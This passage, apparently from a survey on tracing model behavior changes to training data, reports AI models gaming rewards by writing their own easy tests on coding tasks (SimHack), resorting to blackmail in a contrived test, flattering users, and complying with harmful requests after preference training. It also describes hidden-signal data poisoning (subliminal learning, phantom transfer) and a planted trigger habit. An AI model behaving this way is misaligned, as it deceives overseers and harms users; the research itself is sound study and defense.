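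Each question takes three to five times as much compute as the original training run. For one question, this can be less than EK-FAC or TRAK would need, but the compute for those methods hardly grows with the number of questions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to cover many questions together. A developer investigating one kind of drift can also average many answers into a single question. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-weight model. They trained an adapter on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to find the text that had improved the model's answers about hazardous biology. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Two years earlier, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact calculation for a model with more than 300,000 weights.

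A single total for the whole run can still hide an example's effects, because the example can help at one stage of training and hinder at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognize the properties of plants and animals. It learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows in the first stage, because both are animals, but hindered it in the second, when the network had to tell them apart. These two effects could partly cancel out in the total.

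Lee and colleagues confirmed the timing by leaving an example out of training for short periods, which had the largest effect when their method had predicted the greatest influence. They found similar reversals in Pythia, a family of open language models, for example between opening and closing brackets. Their method measures how the losses on two examples vary together when the weights shift slightly. It does not need the curvature matrix, but researchers have to repeat the measurement at every checkpoint they want to study. For a deployed system, knowing when an experience mattered would help a developer choose which checkpoint to restore.

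Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that time and computing power allow. Companies release only the final weights of models like Llama and Qwen, so outsiders can apply path-following methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. A developer can apply them to its own updates if it has kept the checkpoints, the data and the exact order of the data. Even then, the methods hold the later data fixed, which is a limitation for a chatbot whose users react to each new version. Rege found the same limitation in replaying a log.

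## OLMo: tracing behaviors through real post-training data

The researchers in the emergent misalignment experiments knew from the start which examples were bad, but a developer whose model has drifted usually doesn't. Most tests of attribution still rely on planted examples because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, real training data has no known right answer to check a ranking against.

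OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, lets researchers study behavior changes that nobody planted. The institute publishes the finished models, their post-training data, and the checkpoints between stages. Outsiders can look for a behavior that appeared during one stage, rank that stage's examples, and repeat the stage without the top-ranked ones. They have no known cause to check the ranking against, but they can see whether the behavior weakens. Two studies from 2026 did this and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

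### A word limit that turned refusal into compliance

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that OLMo 2 7B picked up in preference training. When they asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused both before and after that stage. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier checkpoint still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95% of attempts. Across 120 harmful requests with similar formatting instructions, all from real chatbot conversations, the share of harmful answers rose sharply during preference training. The rise was even larger in OLMo 2 32B.

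Their method looks for training pairs that differ in the same way as the model's answers before and after training. They ran both checkpoints' answers to the same request through the earlier checkpoint and, as with a persona vector, subtracted one answer's average activations from the other's (here, the earlier checkpoint's from the later one's). This gave a behavior vector $b$. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's in the same way, which gave a vector $d$. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity,

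$$\cos(b,d) = \frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the first number in each vector tracks compliance, the second tracks length, and the behavior vector is (1, 0). In one pair, the accepted answer is more compliant than the rejected one but the same length, so the pair's vector is (2, 0). In a second pair, the accepted answer is more compliant and much longer, so the vector is (3, 4). A dot product ranks the second pair higher, by 3 to 2. Cosine similarity gives the second pair only 0.6 and the first pair 1, because the second pair's answers differ mostly in length.

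To build the behavior vector, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which the earlier checkpoint gave no harmful answer and the later one gave one only when the request included a formatting instruction. They then averaged the resulting vectors into one probe. Adding the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations made it comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its answers to requests without one. This is good evidence that the probe captured this particular fault.

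The top-ranked pairs were harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. The institute had built these pairs automatically. For each prompt, it collected answers from several of 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and accepted the highest-graded one. A refusal can easily lose this way if the grader gives credit for following instructions. The data also contained pairs where the accepted answer refused and the rejected answer complied, which ranked at the bottom.

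The researchers then repeated preference training from the earlier checkpoint with altered versions of the 378,000 pairs.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Removal is the cleanest test of cause, and it shows that 8% of the pairs were responsible for much of the behavior. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse, so part of the 78% comes from new safety training. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on school math problems. The 84% is harder to interpret because dropping four of the 20 models would remove about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000, if all the models had contributed equally. Different ranking methods also gave different sets of four,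 so the result doesn't show that four particular models caused the behavior.

Ranking all the pairs with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost roughly $30. A gradient-based method, LESS, took 128 hours and cost about $320. A GPT-5-mini judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers in each pair cost $500. Both alternatives reduced the behavior less than the probe did when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but they did better at the smallest removal size.

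The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. Running 8,000 requests with and without formatting instructions, 100 times each on two checkpoints, means generating and scoring 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same 150 requests, so it has the same extra cost, but the judge did not need them. A developer who already knew which requests the model had started to answer differently could presumably build the probe with far fewer answers.

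Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) applies a related method to Dolci, a newer OLMo preference dataset with about 260,000 pairs. Goodfire, which sells software for this kind of analysis, predicted from the data alone which behaviors training would strengthen or weaken, and its predictions matched what the models learned with an R² of 0.9. Preference training again made models comply with more harmful requests. Goodfire traced this to groups of pairs such as those that present a harmful request as fiction, and training on corrected data avoided the loss of safety. The models also began to invent web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and to praise nonsensical theories of physics. Goodfire's corrections only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the praise.

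### Habits that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee (2026), whose supervisors were Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, expected filtering to work on supervised fine-tuning data too. They took OLMo 3 7B as it was before post-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the institute's data. To save computing time, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of weights added to a frozen model) instead of the whole model. They then chose seven behaviors to trace:

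- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling people that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behavior, they ranked the documents with a probe, a language-model judge, EK-FAC and a version of Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number of documents at random. Except for refusal, the targeted removals mostly did no better than the random ones. The probe appeared to succeed for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant. It was especially surprising that removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible for the habit of validating feelings did not reduce it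 at all, since only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

The team also trained the model only on coding problems. It still developed the habits, though it used less bold text and validated feelings less often. When they deleted the bold markers from the training data, the model used bold in as many answers as before.

Refusal was the exception in these tests too, because training only on coding problems did not increase it. Adding back the quarter of documents that the probe or the judge ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse again.

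Results like these could mean that the ranking methods were poor. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
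| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad advice, and removing what it flagged eliminated the misalignment. EK-FAC removed slightly more bad advice than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples do more harm than others.

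So the methods work on some problems, but this one was much easier. Half the data was bad, and a reader could recognize the bad half from its subject. The judge's success doesn't show that it could find a faint cause, or one that looked nothing like the behavior. The main tests may also have been too small to detect small benefits from filtering. With 100 questions per behavior, and a habit that appears in about half of the answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of around 7 percentage points.

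Readers of the post raised further doubts. One thought the title was misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the work was not relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another used Claude for a quick replication of the bold-text test and found that removing bold from the right documents did help, but couldn't reproduce the original rise in bold use from 29% to 96%. In the replication, the model already used bold 69% of the time before fine-tuning. The reader suggested that different test questions might explain this and warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. It is also unclear which data the original test changed. The reader understood it to be only the coding data, while Rosser and Lee describe removing bold from the training data generally. The bold-text result is therefore too uncertain to rely on heavily.

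### Why refusal may be easier to trace

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since Xiao and Aranguri traced a loss of refusals, and refusal was the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter. Goodfire's later results fit this pattern, since correcting the data protected refusals but only partly fixed invented links and flattery.

One likely reason is that refusals come from a recognizable part of the data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, when the data included collections designed to teach safe behavior, and fell again during preference training. The form of the data may also matter. In a preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer from the accepted one isolates much of what the pair teaches. A supervised example has no rejected answer to subtract, and it teaches format, tone and opinions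 together.

Even a successful ranking may not explain why a model learned a behavior. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that OLMo 3 learned during preference training to go along with users' delusions. The top-ranked pair favored a compliant answer over a refusal, but the bottom-ranked pair favored a refusal, and the ranking could not show why the compliant examples had the greater effect. A ranking also always puts some example first, even if that example had little effect on the behavior.

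They therefore tried to predict changes in values from the average direction of a whole dataset. The predictions were moderately successful, and a random 1% of the data gave similar ones, so the signal is probably not confined to a few unusual documents. Opposing examples still made a difference, since training on only the half of a dataset that matched the overall change made the change larger, even with less data.

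### Already present, or spread through the data

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the habits that survived filtering. Nearly every fine-tuning document may contribute slightly to them, so it hardly matters which documents a developer removes. Or the model may already have learned an assistant character with these habits, which almost any examples of an assistant at work bring out.

They lean toward thinking the character was already there. Between pretraining and post-training, OLMo 3 is trained on 100 billion tokens of math, code, instructions and reasoning, a stage called mid-training. Some of this text closely resembles the fine-tuning data. After mid-training, the model gave a usable assistant answer to the test questions only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning.

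This difference can make a behavior the model already had look like one it learned in fine-tuning. As a made-up example, suppose the model presents both sides in 60% of its usable answers before and after fine-tuning. The behavior would then appear in 8.7% of all answers before fine-tuning and 29.4% afterward, even though the assistant character had not changed. When the team compared only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay,", the gap between the two models narrowed for every behavior and disappeared for some. The gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning probably did teach those to some extent.

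The team also repeated some experiments on a checkpoint from before mid-training. This checkpoint needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially for the habit of validating feelings, and training on a single subject reproduced the habits less fully. Both differences fit the idea that mid-training supplied much of the assistant character. But filtering still worked less well than the team had expected, so some causes may be spread through the fine-tuning data.

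### Data that pass on a trait without showing it

Models can pick up traits from data that has no visible connection to them, so coding problems might teach a political leaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning*, the team reported that this happens only when the teacher and student share the same base model.

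Each example seems to carry a very weak signal. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, so searching for a few responsible examples would probably fail.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the adapter, which limits how many independent directions of change it can make in each layer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favorite animal. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it usually weakened or vanished when the test used a different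 system prompt from training.

Rosser and Lee used a rank-64 adapter, so some of their results could be specific to adapters. OLMo 3's fine-tuning answers came from other companies' models, so subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely to explain OLMo 3's behaviors.

The condition of a shared base model does hold when a developer trains a model on its own answers, as OpenAI did while ChatGPT's goblin habit was spreading. Deleting every answer that mentions a goblin might then leave some of the habit in place. Nief and colleagues' results make this less worrying for developers who train all the weights. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that students learned the internal direction that produced the teacher's trait even when the students' own answers did not show the trait. A test of behavior could therefore miss what a student had learned.

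A related effect, phantom transfer, occurs between different families of models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary instructions concisely. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns or that a judge found to contain any positive sentiment toward the target. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, such as one that explained an API as "A software intermediary." Yet GPT-4.1, OLMo 2 and other models trained on these answers came to favor the target.

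The team then tried to defend against their own data. A judge told both the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. After the team removed those examples, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 66% of its answers about favorites, compared with 64% after random removal. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the figure to 44%.

How strong the effect was depended on the share of affected examples, not their number. Mixing 2,000 of them with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. This suggests that adding clean data could weaken a trait even when nobody can find the examples that carry it. Answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, had a much larger effect than answers to more constrained ones.

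Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate small habits of wording with particular people and institutions, which would explain why the effect crosses between model families. One of them acknowledged in the discussion of *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that they can't point to the cause in the data even when they know the target. One of the phantom transfer researchers has suggested that the same mechanism could explain the OLMo 3 results. On this view, hints spread through the text lead the model to take on a particular character, which happens to like Catholicism or bold text. That would combine Rosser and Lee's two explanations. A member of their team thinks phantom transfer has a simpler cause, and that a real expert on Catholicism might see a slight slant in every example.

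Real preference data can carry hidden traits too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scores pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, by how much a system prompt describing a trait, such as sycophancy, increases a model's preference for the accepted answer over the rejected one. It then selects pairs based on these scores. Training on the selected pairs made several models more sycophantic. The paper also applies SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that best accounts for a set of preferences. SALVE detected the hidden traits, and on random pairs it almost always returned generic prompts.

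SALVE describes what a set of examples teaches together, so it suits causes spread across many examples better than a ranking does. But the researchers had selected the pairs to carry a strong signal, and finding a weak trait in six months of unsorted user feedback would be much harder.

### Replacing answers to separate the explanations

Deleting a few documents can't distinguish a habit that was already present from one that nearly every document teaches, because the habit survives in both cases. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) describes a better test. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. A habit should vary with the model that wrote the answers if it comes from the answers themselves, but not if almost any assistant data can bring it out.

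Two of Gemini's habits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, appeared after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not after training on OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, so this was probably not subliminal learning in the strict sense. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, hardly depended on which model wrote the training answers.

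The team then looked for smaller sets of prompts that affected each behavior. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer, OLMo's answer or both mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team found a similar result for blackmail with the 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

Google DeepMind's explanation is that when the prompts are missing, related behavior elsewhere in the data still teaches the habit, but a replacement answer shows the model another way to respond. A habit can therefore have both a concentrated cause and a spread-out one. Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce the confusion, and so were its answers to all the other prompts. Leave-out tests underestimate causes like these, just as they underestimated the two identical lessons in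 the one-number model.

The same test would help to explain OLMo 3's habits. Researchers could keep the coding prompts and train on answers from several models, only some of which lean liberal or use a lot of bold text. If the habits appeared whichever model had written the answers, OLMo 3 had probably learned them before fine-tuning. If the habits varied with the source model, they came from the answers. Researchers would need to score only usable assistant answers from the trained models, so that they didn't mistake a failure to respond properly for the absence of a habit.

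Mixing answers from two sources would show how much data it takes to produce a habit. In Google DeepMind's experiments, confusion about dates rose steadily with the share of Gemini's answers, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. The steady rise suggests that many examples each contribute a little, although it doesn't rule out an assistant character that grows stronger with more data.

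Replacement could also be a practical way to repair a deployed model. A developer with a checkpoint from before the drift could use it to answer the suspect prompts again, then retrain the deployed model on those answers instead of the originals. The developer would need to find the right group of prompts, but not the individual examples that caused the change.

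## A planted habit in reinforcement learning: finding the attempts that taught it

The OLMo researchers could rank a fixed set of examples, delete some and retrain on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples as it trains, so removing one attempt would also change the later ones. ChatGPT's goblins and Composer's broken tool calls both came from reinforcement learning, so developers have good reason to want a way to find the attempts that taught a habit.

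This makes it hard to give each attempt the right credit. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 100 attempts, and rewarding that one attempt raises the rate to 2 in 100. The next 100 attempts will contain two goblin mentions on average, and both can earn the reward. The first attempt helped cause the later ones, but a method that scores each attempt only by its direct effect on the weights gives the later ones most of the credit.

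### How GRPO scores an attempt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and the software compares their rewards. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. This score is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

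Suppose one of four attempts earns a reward of 8 and the others earn 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so the rewarded attempt has an advantage of (8 − 2)/3.46 = 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A reward of 1 instead of 8 would give the same advantages. If two of the four attempts earn the reward, those two each have an advantage of 1. If all four earn it, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the weights.

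An attempt's effect therefore depends on the rest of its group. Removing the only rewarded attempt also removes the effect of the other three, because their rewards are then equal.

### A habit with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a habit with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A model would almost never produce "QZXBT" by chance, so Nautiyal first trained it for 200 steps on ten supervised examples of the habit, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with 16 attempts per step. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a randomly chosen half of the attempts could earn a bonus of 8 for containing "QZXBT". About 1,400 to 1,500 of the 16,000 attempts earned it.

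Nautiyal ran this three times with different seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) and tested each final model on 20 prompts containing "frobnitz". The models answered 100%, 40% and 70% of the prompts with QZXBT.

The evidence that the rewarded attempts caused the habit comes from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without those attempts lowered the share of QZXBT answers by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other attempts at random did not change the share on any seed. With 20 test prompts, the drops amount to seven, three and six answers, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the contrast with random removal is clear. On the first seed, the model still gave the QZXBT answer about 65% of the time after retraining without the rewarded attempts, because the supervised warm-up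 had already taught it much of the habit.

### Finding the right steps but not the right attempts

BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal's open test software, compares each attempt's gradient with the gradient for producing the trigger word. Its methods include cosine similarity, a version of TracIn and a simplified version of TRAK. As a control, it also ranks attempts by the size of their gradients, ignoring the trigger word. If 1,500 attempts in a run earned the bonus, a method's precision was the share of its 1,500 top-ranked attempts that had earned it.

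| Method | Precision, whole run | Precision, early steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.383–0.421 | 0.451–0.473 |
| TRAK-style | 0.384–0.415 | 0.441–0.482 |
| TracIn | 0.392–0.413 | 0.452–0.472 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.385–0.422 | 0.450–0.466 |
| Random ranking | 0.081–0.100 | 0.443–0.476 |
| Expected by chance | 0.086–0.094 | 0.432–0.472 |

Over the whole run, the attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance. But gradient size alone did about as well as these methods, and it matched or beat the best of them on two of the three seeds. Within the early steps, every method did about as well as a random ranking.

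Gradient size was so informative because of how GRPO calculates the gradient. A group of attempts that all earn the same reward contributes nothing to it, and the bonus created reward differences within groups that would otherwise have been uniform. Steps with the bonus therefore tended to have larger gradients. Ranking steps by gradient size finds the periods when training was changing the model most, whatever it was learning, so a developer investigating flattery would get the same list as one investigating insecure code.

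The methods could not have done much better within the early steps, because the software recorded only one gradient per step. All 16 attempts in a step shared that gradient, so they tied in every ranking. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58. Developers who save only the combined gradient of each update would face the same limit.

An earlier version of the software had a worse fault. It kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient, which left out the weights for the trigger word. Any ranking based on those records would have been meaningless, and no one could have detected this from the scores alone. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers.

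### Results that changed from run to run

To distinguish attempts within a step, Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each one. The training logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the text), so this test used new attempts generated from checkpoints saved at step 100. Within each group, Nautiyal measured how often a method scored an attempt with QZXBT above one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

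By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the attempts contained QZXBT, which created another confound. Answers without the word had become unusual for the model, so fluency (the average log-probability the model gave to its own words) could distinguish them from answers with it. On the third seed, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721, and cosine similarity with the trigger's gradient at most 0.669. A method can therefore seem to detect the cause of a habit when it only detects how likely the model is to produce an answer.

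To correct for fluency, Nautiyal changed the target to the difference between the gradients of two sentences, one containing the trigger and the other identical except for a neutral word in its place. Nautiyal then used a regression to remove whatever fluency could still predict.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
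| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Seed 1 suggests that the direction of the gradient identifies the responsible attempts and its size does not, while seed 0 suggests the opposite. The result also depended on which attempts the model happened to generate. When the seed 1 checkpoint generated a new set, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The usual confidence interval comes from resampling one set of attempts, so it doesn't account for variation between seeds or between sets of attempts.

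### A signal in single words

When Nautiyal took the gradient for the trigger word alone, instead of the whole answer, it pointed partly in the same direction as the target on all three seeds, with cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. The similarity appeared only when the target came from places where the model had used the word in its answers. With an artificial target that put QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111.

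A long answer can easily hide such a signal. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. One token's gradient points exactly along the target, and the other 99 gradients are the same size but point in unrelated directions. The whole answer's gradient then has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√100 = 0.1 with the target. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found the same problem in supervised fine-tuning on invented facts. The evidence was in a small part of each training document, and averaging over the document diluted it.

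Scoring single words or passages therefore seems more promising than scoring whole attempts. But this test was about as favorable as possible, because the habit was one distinctive token and the model used the same weights to read and write it. The result also shows only that the signal exists, not that a developer could use it to find the attempts that taught the habit.

### Scores that improve training without finding a cause

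*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) successfully used similar scores for a different purpose. It studied PPO, an older algorithm in which a second model predicts the reward and the advantage measures how far the result exceeded that prediction. The study avoided the loop between model and data by analyzing one round at a time. Within a round, the model trains on a fixed set of records, so TracIn could score each record for its effect on one action or on the overall reward.

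The most harmful records usually had badly wrong advantages. In a simple grid game, for example, some moves away from the goal had received positive advantages. The team also followed how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well, whatever the traffic. Later, most came from similar traffic situations. Once the car had learned the behavior, the influence scores were mostly noise.

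Removing harmful records and repeating the round generally improved the result. Doing this in every round matched the best performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task. When the team trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to write less toxic text, filtering out about half of its answers cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) applied the idea to reasoning problems with five language models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They discarded attempts whose gradients pointed away from those of good worked solutions. The resulting models did significantly better than those from the standard methods in 36 of 45 settings. The discarded attempts that had reached the right answer contained flawed or meaningless reasoning more often than the ones kept.

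Both filters did better than random filtering, so the scores contain information about which attempts help. But a filter can improve training by removing attempts that are bad on average, without identifying the ones that taught a particular habit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so the scores do not show what the model would do if it had not trained on a given record.

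A method that covers one round also can't find a cause in an earlier round. Nautiyal tested a simple baseline modeled on this approach. It looked only at late attempts and had zero precision, because the bonus had ended long before. A developer who notices drift after several months would have the same problem, although the baseline isn't a fair test of a method designed to explain single updates.

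### Following an attempt across rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with Hu's, extended the calculation over several rounds. Its formula tracks an attempt's effect through later updates, much as Wang and colleagues' equation does for fixed data, and adds a term to account for a changed model collecting different data.

Scoring records over more than one round sometimes reversed whether they seemed helpful or harmful. In a spacecraft-landing game, some records that helped steady the craft seemed harmful in the short term but improved its later behavior. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

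The team tested the method on two simulated walking robots by removing sets of records and retraining over two rounds, with new data in the second. The scores correlated only weakly with the results, at 0.19 and 0.22, though TracIn's correlations were lower, at 0.06 and 0.14. MAGIC reached 0.97 on supervised fine-tuning, but the tests were very different. The randomness of newly collected data probably limits how well any method can do here.

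Leaving out the term for changed data barely changed these correlations. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to replay a log, since it suggests that an attempt's direct effect on the weights can dominate. But the altered robot had only one round to collect different data, and Liu, Tang and colleagues warn that the effect of changed data may not always be small. Their theoretical limit on the error grows with the number of rounds and assumes a steadily falling learning rate.

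### Exact replay in a simple agent

Tracing works much better when the learner is simple and the log is complete. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that stored the estimated value of each action in a table. They logged every update, so they could replay training exactly, leaving out any experiences they chose. They compared the trained car with versions trained without its bad experiences, or without the penalties for them. They then examined 47 decisions where the trained car acted differently from one of these versions shortly before that version failed. In 46 cases, changing a small group of bad experiences, with a median size of one, made the trained car choose the same action as the failing version.

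At one junction, for instance, the car braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The replay traced this to training episode 435, in which going straight had taken the car off the road. Without that single experience, the car would have gone straight.

A table is an unusually easy case because an experience directly changes only one entry, whereas in a neural network it changes weights that the model uses for everything. Even so, Irfan and colleagues could not say how the car would have explored without the experience, because their replay kept the rest of the log fixed.

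### Tracing prompts instead of attempts

Prompts are more stable to trace than attempts, because a developer who repeats a training run can reuse the same prompts but will get new attempts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen models learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by writing their own easy tests. They fitted a simple simulator to some of the runs to estimate how much cheating increases on the other prompts when a cheat on one prompt is rewarded.

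The prompts with the largest estimated effects were not simply those with the most common failures. In one setting, the model at first rarely cheated by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, but this cheat eventually became dominant. The team also used the simulator to choose better orders for the prompts. In real training runs, cheating took 96.6% longer on average to become dominant with these orders than with ordinary ones.

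The timing also varied between runs of the same recipe, which supports Nautiyal's warning about single runs. In Nautiyal's main experiment, the final strength of the habit differed by up to 60 percentage points between seeds, more than the largest drop from removing the rewarded attempts. So a developer who tried leave-out retraining once and saw the habit weaken could not tell whether removing the suspect data had caused it.

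### What this means for models trained on live use

BehaviorTrace is a small study by one independent researcher. It covers one model, one algorithm and one artificial habit that began with supervised examples. The tests on individual attempts used one checkpoint per run and one attribution method. Gradient size may also confound the scores differently under algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The results therefore don't show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally, but a method can score four times better than chance without identifying the responsible attempts, as happened here. A developer should check any such score against gradient size and fluency, and over several runs.

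Nautiyal notes that a simpler method, searching for QZXBT and checking which attempts had high advantages, would nearly reproduce the correct list. OpenAI used a similar word search to trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Attribution would be more valuable for a habit like flattery, which has no distinctive word to search for, but nobody knows whether the token-level signal would persist for such a habit.

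Finding the responsible attempts would be harder still in a product like Composer, which Cursor retrained on live use. A user normally sees one answer to a request, so there may be no group of attempts at the same prompt to compare. The developer also can't rerun live use with several seeds. For now, checking what the reward favors is a more reliable first step than ranking individual interactions. A developer who wants to be able to rank them later would need to save the text of each interaction, its reward and the checkpoint that produced it, since hashes were not enough even for Nautiyal's small experiment.

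## Repeated fine-tuning: how ordinary data weakens safety training

Most of the unwanted habits described so far came from a faulty reward or bad examples. But a model can also lose good behavior while training on harmless data. For example, after a few rounds of fine-tuning on math problems or medical questions, a chatbot may start to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. A developer may find no bad examples in the data, although some harmless examples do much more damage than others.

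### Testing old behavior after every task

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training on a new task changes weights that mattered for an old one, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The new task's loss doesn't measure the old behavior, so nothing in the training protects it.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed measuring forgetting by testing a model on every task each time it finishes one. The table shows scores of this kind from *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The model, Qwen3-4B, had already trained on general instructions before it trained on school math problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order.

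| Tested after training on | Math | Medical | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 76.6 | 55.5 | 50.1 |
| Medical | 44.1 | 59.4 | 50.1 |
| Reading | 40.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 |

If $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and there are $T$ tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure of backward transfer is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Math scores fell from 76.6 to 40.4, and scores on medical questions fell from 59.4 to 58.5. The average drop was about 18.5 points, but nearly all the loss was in math, and most of it happened during the medical training.

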